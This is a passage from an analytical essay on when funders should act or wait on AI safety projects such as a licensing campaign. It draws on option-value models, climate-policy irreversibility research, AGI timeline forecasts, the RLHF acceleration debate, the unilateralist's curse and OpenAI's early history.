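Both objections are good if the goal is the welfare of everyone who will ever live. The model's design also makes exploring attractive, because one visit reveals everything and the loss has a fixed limit. The funder wants much the same properties from a small, reversible project. The simulations are good evidence that such projects are worth doing where feedback exists, but they can't show that a safety project provides feedback about the far future.

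A related proposal drops the rule that an act must be better under every estimate to be preferable. In Magnus Vinding's essay, which won a prize in the EA Forum's August 2026 competition on DiGiovanni's argument, an act can be preferable to a greater or lesser degree (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). One of Vinding's measures divides the difference between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. The essay suggests that strategies such as research and building up flexible resources might do well by such a standard.

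If the campaign is worth between −44 and +46 and the study between −5 and +25, the midpoints are 1 and 10, and the half-widths are 45 and 15. Dividing the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths gives 9/60, or 0.15, in favour of the study. If the study's range were −15 to +15 instead, the measure would be slightly negative and favour the campaign. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the ends of such ranges are hopelessly vague. Vinding's proposal requires less than DiGiovanni's rule, but the funder would still need to know roughly where its ranges end.

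The competition attracted 76 essays. The judges, including DiGiovanni, said their minds hadn't changed significantly, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000 reserved for an outstanding entry.

### Choosing a narrower goal

The funder could instead judge the campaign by its effects over the next few years or decades, the scale on which Karnofsky found 60/40 odds more reasonable. DiGiovanni accepts that people can trust their best guesses where they understand the mechanisms well and have succeeded in similar cases. A narrower goal brings the funder closer to meeting those conditions. Within ten years of a licensing law, researchers could find out how many models the regulator had refused, whether small companies had left the market and how many officials had gone to work for the companies they used to regulate.

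Near-term effects can also have the opposite sign from what people expected. *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare* gives the example of campaigns to reduce cow farming, which could increase suffering by allowing wild animal populations to grow, or by leading people to switch to smaller animals, since more of them are killed for the same amount of meat. People did notice these possibilities, however, and can investigate them by counting animals and tracking what shoppers buy. It is much harder to investigate how a law will affect civilization in a million years.

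Some near-term effects of licensing would remain hard to see. If a law is meant to prevent a rare catastrophe, a decade without one is weak evidence that the law worked. The funder might learn how much licensing costs well before it learns whether licensing was needed.

A narrower goal is right for a funder who mostly cares about people alive today, but a funder who cares just as much about the distant future needs a reason to set that future aside. One possible reason is "bracketing", which means basing decisions on the consequences one isn't clueless about and leaving out the rest. DiGiovanni says that someone who accepts bracketing should arguably prioritize near-term causes, which might mean funding a malaria charity rather than an AI campaign. DiGiovanni also doubts that the best versions of bracketing will provide clear guidance. Even a donation for bed nets seems good for some people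 in the far future and bad for others, and it is unclear how to leave all of those people out.

The case for reversible safety work is therefore strongest for funders with goals whose progress they can check. A funder who wants to reduce the chance of an AI disaster in the next twenty years can expect to learn something useful from a study of licensing.

### Who will hold the option?

Even if the answer arrives in time, the funder may not be the one who gets to act on it. To handle the trade-off between losing control of AI and concentrating power in a few hands, Wiblin suggested in the 80,000 Hours interview preparing policies in both directions and choosing later, depending on which threat looked worse.

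Karnofsky replied that option value in policy is "kind of a bad concept". A charity or company that doesn't know what to do can sensibly keep its own options open. Giving a government the power to choose either course is different, because nobody knows who will use that power. Karnofsky recalled that people had sometimes been excited about giving government more power and sometimes about giving it less.

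The economists' result that news can't lower the expected value of waiting assumes that the person who learns is also the one who chooses. The theorem in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) also concerns a single agent, one refining its own values. Neither result implies that people gain when someone with different aims becomes better informed. A government that learned exactly how licensing affects its opponents could use that knowledge against them.

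#### Handing the decision to a successor

Suppose the funder lets a new board decide whether to run the campaign, and that the board will know for certain whether the campaign helps or harms. With probability h, the board does what the funder would have wanted. Otherwise it does the reverse, dropping a good campaign or running a bad one. Leaving the decision to the board is worth 48h − 25.6(1 − h).

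| Chance that the board chooses as the funder would | Value of leaving the decision to it |
|---|---|
| 100% | 48.0 |
| 90% | 40.6 |
| 73% | 28.1 |
| 50% | 11.2 |
| 35% | 0.2 |
| 20% | −10.9 |

Below about 73%, the funder would do better to launch today, even with a 40% chance of harm. Below about 35%, it would be better if nobody could ever run the campaign. A slightly careless board that shares the funder's goals is well above these thresholds, but one that has come to depend on donations from AI companies might not be.

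Keeping the option oneself reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A commenter on *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* thought that option value works best when people keep their own options open, but worried about losing one's ideals or becoming selfish. This concern is small over six months but much larger over thirty years, by which time the funder's staff may all have changed.

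#### When the worst outcomes also remove the exit

Some people think humanity should avoid extinction even if it is unclear whether the future will be good, because later generations can always decide to stop. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* replies that in the worst futures, people are very unlikely to be able or willing to stop. It quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious control. It also quotes Lukas Gloor, who points out that if thoughtful altruists are in charge, they will already have averted most bad futures.

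Gloor still thinks option value makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, because later generations will know more and some risks will remain for them to reduce even if they have reflected carefully. Gloor concludes that some effort should go into improving the future as well as preventing extinction, and doesn't suggest making extinction more likely.

The same problem can affect a licensing law that Congress is free to repeal. Suppose the funder's campaign succeeds and repealing a bad law would undo all its harm. If Congress repealed half of all bad laws, regardless of how bad they were, the option to repeal would raise the value of launching from 28 to 44.

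But suppose bad licensing laws come in two equally likely kinds. One kind is clumsy and does 20 units of harm, and Congress repeals it 90% of the time. With the other kind, the largest AI companies capture the regulator and use it to shut out competitors. This does 140 units of harm, and Congress repeals it only 10% of the time, because the same companies have become powerful in Washington. The average harm is still 80 and Congress still repeals half of all bad laws, but launching is now worth only 34.4, because the laws Congress repeals are mostly the less harmful ones.

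The average rate at which mistakes are corrected can therefore be misleading. The funder would need to know whether the people who can end the law would still be willing to if it went badly wrong. Captured regulators are unlikely to recommend their own abolition, and a government that uses licences to punish its critics has a reason to keep the licences.

#### Options held by companies

A similar problem arises if the funder pays for tests that help an AI company decide whether to release a model. The company can make a better-informed choice, but it collects most of the profits from a release and bears only part of any harm. So it may respond to a clear warning but explain away an ambiguous one. The tests are more valuable if the company has agreed in advance what result would stop a release, or if someone else also sees the results.

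If Congress doesn't create a licensing office for AI, the decision whether to release the next powerful model stays largely with the companies. A funder who distrusts governments therefore has to compare how officials would use a licensing power with how the companies already use theirs before ruling out new government powers over AI. Even if officials were quite likely to misuse the power, they could still be a better choice than the companies.

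## What does it cost to keep options open?

A funder who delays a decision about licensing to avoid an irreversible mistake may let an AI company make one in the meantime. Companies continue to release models while the funder waits, and a release can be as hard to undo as a law. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can keep a copy.

Climate economists have studied the same difficulty since at least the early 1990s. A power company that scraps working machines to buy cleaner ones can't get its money back if warming turns out to be mild. But carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so failing to cut emissions is also hard to reverse. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, calls the money a sunk cost of acting and the avoided damage a "sunk benefit". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores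 both, and the first omission biases it toward early action while the second biases it against.

### Sunk money and lasting damage

Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, illustrates the conflict with two decisions 40 years apart. Each time, society can spend 6% of its national income to cut emissions from 10 units to 2, or spend nothing. Carbon dioxide is equally likely to turn out to be harmless or to do serious damage. Society finds out which before the second decision, and by then half of the first period's emissions have left the atmosphere.

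If the news is bad, society will cut emissions the second time, whatever it did the first time. It will then lose 17% of its income to climate damage if it did nothing at first, and 8% if it cut emissions from the start. An early cut therefore has a 50% chance of saving 9% of income, or 4.5% on average. That is less than the 6% an early cut costs, so society should wait.

If none of the carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere, the average saving rises to about 7.5% and society should act at once. In that case, if cutting emissions costs 8% of income instead of 6%, acting and waiting are about equally good.

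The example illustrates the effect of how long damage lasts more than the value of information. In the version where half the gas disappears, a society that never learned anything would still cut emissions at the second decision, and an early cut would still cost 6% and save 4.5%. Pindyck says "We don't know" which irreversibility matters more for actual climate policy.

### Which is stronger?

Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, notes that someone who expects to learn more may be tempted to emit less today, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in pollution controls that could turn out to be a waste. Kolstad found in an earlier model, which Pindyck summarizes, that faster learning favours lower emissions today if society can recover the cost of the controls. If it can't recover all of the cost, faster learning could favour either lower or higher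 emissions.

Several calculations from the 1990s favoured delay. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, Ulph and Ulph (1997) showed that even the simplest model of global warming fails Epstein's test for whether the prospect of learning favours early action or delay, and they derived a separate condition under which it favours early action. But when they adapted an existing empirical model in the working-paper version, the prospect of better information lowered the best level of emission cuts today for most of the values they tried. Kolstad's numerical model gave a similar result, in that sunk investment was a reason to spend less on controls but the permanence of the gases wasn't a reason to spend more.

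Irreversibility affects today's decision only if people might later want to reverse what they did. Suppose even the worst possible news about warming would lead governments to emit much less, but not to remove carbon from the air. Then their inability to remove it makes no difference to the plan.

Pindyck also found that uncertainty favours delay. In the main 1998 model, the damage from each unit of pollution drifts unpredictably, and society can make a permanent cut in emissions at any time. Without uncertainty, the cut is worth making once the damage is high enough that its benefits cover its cost. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as the damage becomes more volatile. With a 4% discount rate and no trend in the damage, a volatility of 10% a year multiplies the threshold by about 1.4, and 20% doubles it.

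Cutting emissions commits society to costs far into the future, while a short delay adds only the emissions from that period. Pindyck cautions that the model's assumption that the whole cost of the policy is sunk may be extreme.

Other models suggest the opposite. Narain and Fisher (1998), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Catastrophic Global Warming*, added the possibility of a catastrophe that permanently ends all well-being, and changed the definitions of irreversible capital and irreversible gases. They found that the build-up of gases mattered more than sunk investment, especially if cutting emissions made the catastrophe less likely. Pindyck criticized this way of modelling a catastrophe, which in effect just raises the discount rate. Saphores and Carr found no simple rule when uncertainty is small, but concluded that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is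 large enough, which is nearly the reverse of Pindyck's result.

More recent work on tipping points, where warming sets off a large change that nobody can stop, also favours early action. Lontzek, Cai and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points*, found that the risk of a rapid, high-impact tipping event more than triples the best carbon tax today. They based the chance of tipping on experts' opinions, so the result depends on how good those opinions are. An overlapping team, Cai, Judd and colleagues (2015), noted in *Environmental tipping points significantly affect the cost−benefit assessment of climate policies* that most analyses recommending weak policies had left such events out.

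Unrecoverable costs are a reason to wait and irreversible damage is a reason to act early, but neither reason is stronger in general. Delay does well in models where damage builds up gradually and none of the cost of acting can be recovered, while early action does well where delay could set off a catastrophe that acting would have made less likely.

### A lasting law and a lasting disaster

In AI safety, a mistaken law or institution is like the sunk investment, since it may last long after people recognize the mistake. An AI deployment that a law would have prevented is like the carbon dioxide, and so is a catastrophe, though the damage from a catastrophe may be entirely permanent.

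Whether six months of inaction matters depends on which of these harms the funder is worried about. If people are gradually relying more on AI systems they don't understand, another six months makes the problem a little worse, and Pindyck's reason for delay applies. If the danger is a single release that lets someone make a biological weapon, that release might happen during the six months. People would then badly want to take the model back, so the irreversibility would deserve full weight.

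Fear of a catastrophe is also a reason to act, whether or not we expect to learn more. In another of Pindyck's examples, warming of 2°C that is sure to happen costs 4% of national income. A 25% chance of 8°C gives the same average warming but an average cost of 10%, because damage grows faster than temperature. Even a society that doesn't mind risk should therefore pay more to avoid the gamble than to avoid the certain warming. If the damage from AI accidents also grows faster than their size, a funder who plans for the average accident will undervalue a law that prevents the worst ones.

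Waiting may also fail to reduce uncertainty. Pindyck reports that between the 2007 and 2014 reports of the UN's climate panel, scientists became less certain about how strongly carbon dioxide warms the planet, despite seven years of research.

### When the chance to act may disappear

In the licensing example, launching the campaign now is worth 28 units and waiting to learn whether it helps or harms is worth 48. This assumes that the funder can still launch in six months. Suppose instead there is a probability q that the chance disappears before the information arrives, perhaps because Congress passes a different law and loses interest. If the chance disappears, the funder gets nothing. Waiting is then worth 48(1 − q), and launching now is better if

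48(1 − q) < 28, or q > 20/48, which is about 42%.

A steady risk of about 9% a month would bring q to that level over six months.

On average, it makes no difference whether the opportunity might vanish or is certain to shrink. If a campaign launched in six months would have a fraction d of the effect of one launched today, waiting is worth 60d. The funder should therefore wait unless d is below about 47%, meaning that delay would destroy more than half of the campaign's effect.

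The threshold for q depends heavily on how likely the campaign is to do harm:

| Chance of harm | Launch now | Wait, if the chance is sure to last | Launch now if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 64 | 0% |
| 30% | 46 | 56 | 18% |
| 40% | 28 | 48 | 42% |
| 50% | 10 | 40 | 75% |
| 5/9 (about 56%) | 0 | 35.6 | 100% |

A deadline is a reason to launch only if launching now is better than never launching, which it isn't when the chance of harm is above 5/9.

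The table also assumes that the information is free and always right. A perfectly accurate pilot that costs 5 units is worth waiting for only if q is below about 31%. If the pilot is right 90% of the time, the limit falls to 19%. At 80% accuracy it is below 1%, because the pilot is then barely worth the delay even if the window is certain to stay open.

#### Closing at the wrong moment

So far we have assumed that the window is equally likely to close whether the campaign would help or harm. In practice, it may be more likely to close if the campaign would help, because licensing does the most good when dangerous AI is coming soon, and that is also when there is the least time left to pass a law.

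Suppose the window has a 50% chance of closing if the campaign would help and no chance of closing if it would harm. The overall q is 30%, well below the threshold, but waiting is worth only 0.6 × 80 × 0.5 = 24, so the funder should launch now. The funder loses nothing by missing the chance to run a harmful campaign, so the decision depends on how likely the window is to close in the cases where the funder would have used it.

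Conversely, a serious but limited AI accident might both show that licensing is needed and make Congress more eager to pass it. The funder would then lose less by waiting, although the accident would have harmed people.

#### Paying to keep the window open

A funder can sometimes pay to keep an option open. If q is 50%, waiting is worth 24 and launching now is worth 28, so the funder should launch now. But if paying a few staff to keep sympathetic members of Congress interested would lower q to 20%, waiting would be worth 38.4. That is 10.4 more than launching now, so the funder should pay up to 10.4 for the staff.

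Kolstad's *Learning and stock effects in environmental regulation* suggests that a temporary carbon tax may be better than a permanent one because it leaves more flexibility. A temporary tax still limits the damage while people learn.

### Rivals and the value of waiting

Real-options theory has a parallel result about competitors. The owner of an ordinary financial option can hold it until it expires, but if a firm waits to develop a new product, another firm may do so first. Grenadier (2002) found that competition "drastically erodes the value of the option to wait".

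Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, describes the extreme case, in which two identical firms can make the same irreversible investment and whoever moves first takes everything. Each firm wants to wait for more information, but also to invest just before the other does. If one plans to invest in June, the other should invest in May, which gives the first a reason to choose April. They keep moving earlier until the investment is barely profitable. Waiting then has no value, and the ordinary rule of investing whenever the expected profit is positive applies again.

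A funder could face something similar if an industry group were planning a campaign for a weak federal law that would settle the question for years. If the funder thinks the group is more than 42% likely to succeed within six months, it should launch its own campaign now. The group may then speed up its plans, leaving both sides to campaign with less information than they wanted.

The same pressure may affect AI companies deciding when to release a model. Each might prefer to test for another three months, but not if its competitors would use those months to win its customers. A licensing law that made them all wait would restore some of the value of waiting. So a funder who wants to keep society's options open might have reason to back such a law even though it is hard to repeal. The study keeps the funder's own options open but doesn't slow the releases.

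#### When rivalry makes people wait longer

Rivalry can delay research as well as hasten it. In Weeds's main model, two firms compete for a patent, and starting research first doesn't guarantee winning because discoveries come at random. Under some conditions, each firm would start as soon as the other did, so neither gains by going first. Both do better if the race begins later, so they may wait even longer than a firm with no competitor would. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone starts the final sprint.

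Going second can also be an advantage in itself. Dai, Jiang and Wang (2023), in *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty with First- and Second-mover Advantages*, studied two firms where the later one has lower costs, and found that this delays entry significantly. A funder that can learn from the mistakes of another group's licensing campaign has a similar reason to wait. But if every funder waits for this reason, nobody runs the first campaign, so there is nothing to learn from.

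The loss from waiting also depends on whether the others interested in the law are rivals. A funder that delays loses much less than 48q if another foundation wants the same law and would campaign for it anyway, but may lose the full amount if the only others interested are opponents.

### How soon might the window close?

A licensing law might come too late, for example if very powerful AI arrives first. Forecasts of when such AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind.

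Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives one of the shortest timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that he puts the chance at over 50%, with 65% as a provisional figure. Legg has used "minimal AGI" to mean an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can.

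The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, in which AI rapidly improves AI until it is better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster (a person with an outstanding forecasting record) said 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Both answers assume that AI reaches this milestone this century. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before some of the year's largest advances in AI mathematics.

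To compare these with the 42% threshold, suppose that each milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't arrived already. The forecasts then imply these chances that it arrives during a six-month study:

| Forecast | Milestone | Chance within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 65% before 2028 | Minimal AGI | 38% |
| Erdil, 20% before 2029 | AI better than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | 5% |
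| Erdil, median of 2040 | Full automation | 2–3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, medians of 2047 and 2050 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Under 2% |

Even Legg's forecast is slightly below the threshold, and the others are far below it. The steady rate is a rough assumption that probably overstates the near-term chance in the longer forecasts, because those forecasters may place most of the probability in later years.

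But q differs from the probability of AGI. The window could stay open after minimal AGI arrives, since AI that matches a typical person needn't end lawmaking. It could also close much earlier for political reasons. For example, the federal bill that would stop states from regulating how developers build AI could block a state licensing pilot for three years. The end of the current Congress in January 2027 is a less serious deadline than it looks, because supporters of the licensing bills that lapse then can introduce them again.

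A law also takes time to pass and implement. Suppose that takes 18 months, and that a law arriving after minimal AGI does neither good nor harm. If Legg's rate continued, a campaign launched today would have about a 24% chance of producing a law in time, compared with about 15% for one launched in six months. Both plans lose most of their value, but the comparison between them stays the same. On such a forecast, the funder should consider whether another project could help sooner before deciding when to launch this one.

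### Less time to learn and less time to repair

Short timelines make q larger, which may favour acting at once, but they also leave less time to repair a mistake. If a licensing law turns out to be bad in 2030, Congress has two decades to amend it before powerful AI arrives in 2050, but only a year if powerful AI arrives in 2031. With so little time, the bad law may still be in force when its effects matter most.

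Suppose the funder can undo a share r of the harm after launching. Launching now is worth 28 + 32r, as before, and waiting is worth 48(1 − q). Shorter timelines raise q and lower r, so both plans lose value:

| Timelines | Chance the window closes (q) | Share of harm the funder can undo (r) | Launch now | Wait and learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10% | 60% | 47.2 | 43.2 |
| Short | 30% | 10% | 31.2 | 33.6 |
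| Very short | 50% | 0% | 28 | 24 |

With these invented figures, the funder should launch if timelines are long, wait if they are short, and launch if they are very short. Someone who argues for hurrying because timelines are short therefore also needs to say how much faster the chance to act is disappearing than the chance to correct a mistake.

When there is less time to learn, a shorter study may be better. If the window has a 50% chance of closing in six months at a steady rate, it has about a 29% chance of closing in three. A three-month study would also delay the campaign less. If that delay reduced the campaign's effect by a tenth and the study were right 90% of the time, the plan would be worth 32.3, compared with 28 for launching at once and 24 for waiting for a perfect six-month study. At 80% accuracy, the plan would be worth only 26.5, so the funder should launch without the study.

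AI tools might help researchers finish sooner, especially if the work is comparing old laws or looking for loopholes, but they can't show how a new regulator will behave after ten years.

### Would the argument have delayed the industrial revolution?

The argument for caution about irreversible changes might count against nearly all progress. Two people debated this in an online discussion about slowing AI down. One argued that extra years of study before training the most powerful systems would make humanity less likely to get stuck with a poor outcome. They thought raising the chance of "utopia" rather than mediocrity by 2% mattered far more than reaching utopia ten years sooner.

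One objection to the argument for keeping options open is that it seems to recommend delaying every large change, since large changes are generally harder to reverse than small ones. If people had followed it in the past, they would have delayed many kinds of social, material and moral progress, including the industrial revolution.

The first person doubted that people in the eighteenth century could have used the extra time to learn anything helpful. If they could have, delay might have been right. Industrialization went well overall, but that doesn't show that caution would have been a mistake at the time.

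The reply is a good one, because the case for waiting depends on learning something. That case therefore doesn't apply to most past inventions, but supporters of delaying AI have to say what they expect to learn.

Whether a ten-year delay is worth a two-percentage-point higher chance of a good future depends on how much one cares about the distant future. Suppose a good future would last N years, each equally valuable, and a mediocre one has no value. The higher chance adds 0.02N good years in expectation and the delay loses at most ten, so delay is better if N is more than 500. Someone who mainly cares about people alive today would count differently, since many of them would die during the ten years.

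Industrialization may also look better in hindsight than it was. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that looking only at the net result of large technological changes, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, misses their immense harms, which can last for generations. A slower transition might have spared some of the people who were harmed, or it might have kept their grandchildren poor for longer.

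### Money left unspent

Donors can also miss opportunities by holding on to their money. The later note on Schubert and Garfinkel's post raised a worry about unspent money, prompted by the possibility that Anthropic or OpenAI would go public, which could bring a great deal of new money to effective altruism. Its author thought there might be good reasons to spend the money quickly. Schubert and Garfinkel had already acknowledged that option value may not matter much if the best opportunities are fleeting.

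Returns on the unspent money are unlikely to make up for missed opportunities. If the funder's savings grow by 5% in six months and the campaign's effects grow in proportion to its budget, waiting is worth 50.4 instead of 48. That raises the threshold for q only from 42% to 44%. Donors who keep their wealth in AI companies' shares might earn much more than 5% if AI advances quickly, but they would then have less time to spend the money.

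Donors don't have to put new money into large commitments immediately. A donor who is unsure about licensing could fund the study now, and the staff needed to preserve the opportunity for licensing, but hold back the campaign's budget until the results arrive.

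## How reversible are research projects and organizations?

The six-month study of licensing is easy to stop. If the funder stops paying in the third month, the researchers go back to other work and the funder loses little beyond the money already spent. Published findings are harder to take back. If the researchers post a list of ways to get around a licence, companies' lawyers can save a copy and keep it after the page is deleted.

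Doing research and publishing it are separate decisions. Researchers can publish a result later if they hold it back now, but they can't unpublish it, so delaying publication can have quasi-option value even when the study is small. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, as Down To Earth's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* recounts. The licensing researchers could likewise show their list to the congressional staff drafting a bill, and publish it once the drafters had closed the loopholes. In the meantime, fewer people could check the list for mistakes.

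The harm a publication does depends partly on how soon others would have found the same thing. If the lawyers would have spotted the loopholes within three months, publishing gives them a head start of at most three months. That hardly matters if a law is years away, but matters a lot if Congress is about to vote. A head start can also have effects that outlast it, such as a rush of investment.

### Training on human feedback

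The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that safety researchers developed and that was later used for ChatGPT. *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) gives a first-hand history. Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. Before then, most researchers Christiano talked to thought the method was impractical because human judgements are expensive. Christiano wanted to show that it could work, and then to study how it would fail.

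OpenAI completed its first project applying the method to language models in 2019, and a follow-up paper made the method look ready for use in products. Some of the team, led by Ryan Lowe, began applying it. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to work on theory, and Jan Leike took over the research team. By then, Christiano could hardly have stopped the project.

Christiano still defends the work, arguing that researchers learn more about a method's flaws by building it than by speculating, and that more ambitious safety proposals use many of the same parts. Christiano also thinks it is generally unwise to hold back methods that make AI do what people want, and compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. It was never realistic to hope that nobody would use RLHF because nobody had thought of it.

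Christiano's "wild guess" about the harm is that their own work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum where it appeared, argued that the effect was much larger. He guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He said no other lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF for itself, apart from Anthropic, which shared many of the same people. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought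 people would have noticed sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the money than it first seemed. Habryka counted total AI investment, which was $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that and thought it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the decision to release ChatGPT at all. Habryka thought the extra money would speed up AI three to five times as much as typical AI spending, which would turn one or two weeks into about three to ten. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies.

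The evidence on how much RLHF itself mattered is thin. OpenAI released one model trained on written examples and highly rated answers, then a similar one trained with RLHF. Christiano described the difference as real but modest, and others pointed out that the two models might also have learned from different text. Habryka's best evidence was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. But the claim that Microsoft trained it without RLHF was an outsider's guess.

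Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers achieved nothing, and if they wouldn't have, the safety researchers are to blame for speeding up AI. Christiano answered that most research makes things happen sooner or in a different way, and that one has to compare the size of the good and bad effects. This seems right, and it also limits the sense in which publishing RLHF was irreversible. OpenAI couldn't have taken the method back once other companies had read the papers. But if those companies would have found it two years later anyway, publication changed those two years and whatever began during them, such as the investment that followed ChatGPT. The disagreement is mostly about how much began in that time because of publication.

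All these figures are guesses, and Christiano is judging their own work. Even if people agreed on a figure, they still wouldn't know whether RLHF did net harm, because a few weeks of acceleration could matter more or less than what researchers learned about training AI systems.

### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI's researchers could publish without anyone else's permission, and so could any other group with the same idea. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse situations in which several people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, even if all of them care only about the common good. In *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, Freitas-Groff (2017) gives the example of five people who could each release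 a dangerous technology. Four decide against it, but the fifth releases it anyway.

The licensing campaign illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose five funders could each launch the national campaign, which still has a 40% chance of doing harm. Each funder runs its own pilot, which gives the right answer 80% of the time, independently of the others. Assume that a second launch would have no further effect, and ignore the cost of the pilots.

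| Who decides | Chance that a good campaign goes ahead | Chance that a harmful one goes ahead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, using one pilot | 80% | 20% | 33.3 |
| Five funders, any of whom can launch | Over 99.9% | 67% | 30.8 |
| Five funders, who follow the majority of the pilots | 94% | 6% | 43.7 |
| Five funders, any of whom can block the launch | 33% | Under 0.1% | 15.7 |

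Five funders acting separately have five times as much evidence as one funder but still get a worse result. If they pool their results and follow the majority, they do much better. Giving each funder a veto would work badly in this case because they would block two out of three good campaigns.

The unilateralist's curse depends on the step being hard to undo, as publication is. If one of five funders launched a campaign and the other four could call it off, a single optimist would do much less damage.

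Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to the group. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* presents the curse as a problem only for people who forget their own fallibility. A funder whose pilot went well, but who knows that the other four went badly, should put the chance that the campaign helps at only about 2%, so it would hold back without needing a rule. In practice it may see only that nobody else has launched, which is weaker evidence because the others may never have run a pilot or may not have the money.

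Deferring to the group has drawbacks too. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. Freitas-Groff suggests that people may already conform too much when they think alone, so they might happen to conform about the right amount when they share a decision. A funder that follows everyone else will also miss good projects that only it can see. These drawbacks are a strong reason to go ahead alone with a small study, because a mistake does little harm and everyone can learn from the result. They are a weaker reason to publish something dangerous alone, because asking a few other people first is a small burden compared with the harm publication could do.

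### Is it easier to stop than to start?

Unlike a published idea, an organization needs staff and a budget to keep going, so its funders can in principle end it by withdrawing their money. In an online discussion of whether AI safety research might do harm, the opening essay argued that people should continue the research while unsure of its value, because stopping a research programme is much easier than starting one. A commenter thought the opposite was often true, because an activity can be very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if outsiders can't easily judge whether it is worthwhile. The essay's author found that reasonable.

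The essay's argument fits the six-month study well, since the researchers know from the start that the money will run out. The commenter's argument fits a permanent institute better. If a funder suspected that its licensing institute was doing harm, it would probably consult licensing experts, many of whom would work at the institute.

Lewis (2002), in *Confronting the Myth of Agency Immortality*, found that about 62% of the agencies the US government created between 1946 and 1997 had closed by the end of that period. In 1976, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman had reported that 148 of the 175 US federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis argued that Kaufman's sample could make agencies look more durable than they are, because it left out some types, such as regulatory commissions.

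Part of the gap arises because Lewis and Kaufman defined an agency's death differently. Lewis counted an agency as dead if its name and functions both changed, while Kaufman did so only if the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Some agencies that Lewis counted as dead may therefore have continued with much the same people doing somewhat different work, so closing an agency may not undo its effects.

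Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, tested the common belief that an agency becomes steadily safer as it ages. In their model, politicians close an agency only after they have learned something about it, so a new agency is fairly safe at first. Closing an agency also costs money, so politicians should be least likely to do it when the deficit is high. The data on American agencies matched the first prediction, because the risk of closure didn't simply fall with age.

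That is encouraging for a funder who hopes people will recognize a mistake and act on it, but politicians also close agencies for other reasons. In Britain between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than those that met them, and the replacements performed no better. A high closure rate shows that agencies can end, but it doesn't show that the harmful ones do.

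Congress can also try to protect an agency, for example by giving its leaders fixed terms. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* notes that Congress still ended the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1985 and the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, although scholars generally assume that such protections last.

These figures are only a rough guide to safety nonprofits, which can close without a legislative vote. A nonprofit may be much easier to end than an agency if it depends on a few donors, or much harder if it finds other sources of money.

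### OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations and later raised enormous sums from other sources. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Backers committed $1 billion, although the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. Cash donations eventually totaled $137 million, according to OpenAI (2024).

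Four years later the founders had decided they needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced a company that could take investors' money, under the control of the nonprofit's board, which then included Holden Karnofsky. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the mission ahead of their financial stakes. OpenAI said it was focusing on technology, not commercial products. By 2020 it was building its first product, because it needed to show investors that it could earn revenue.

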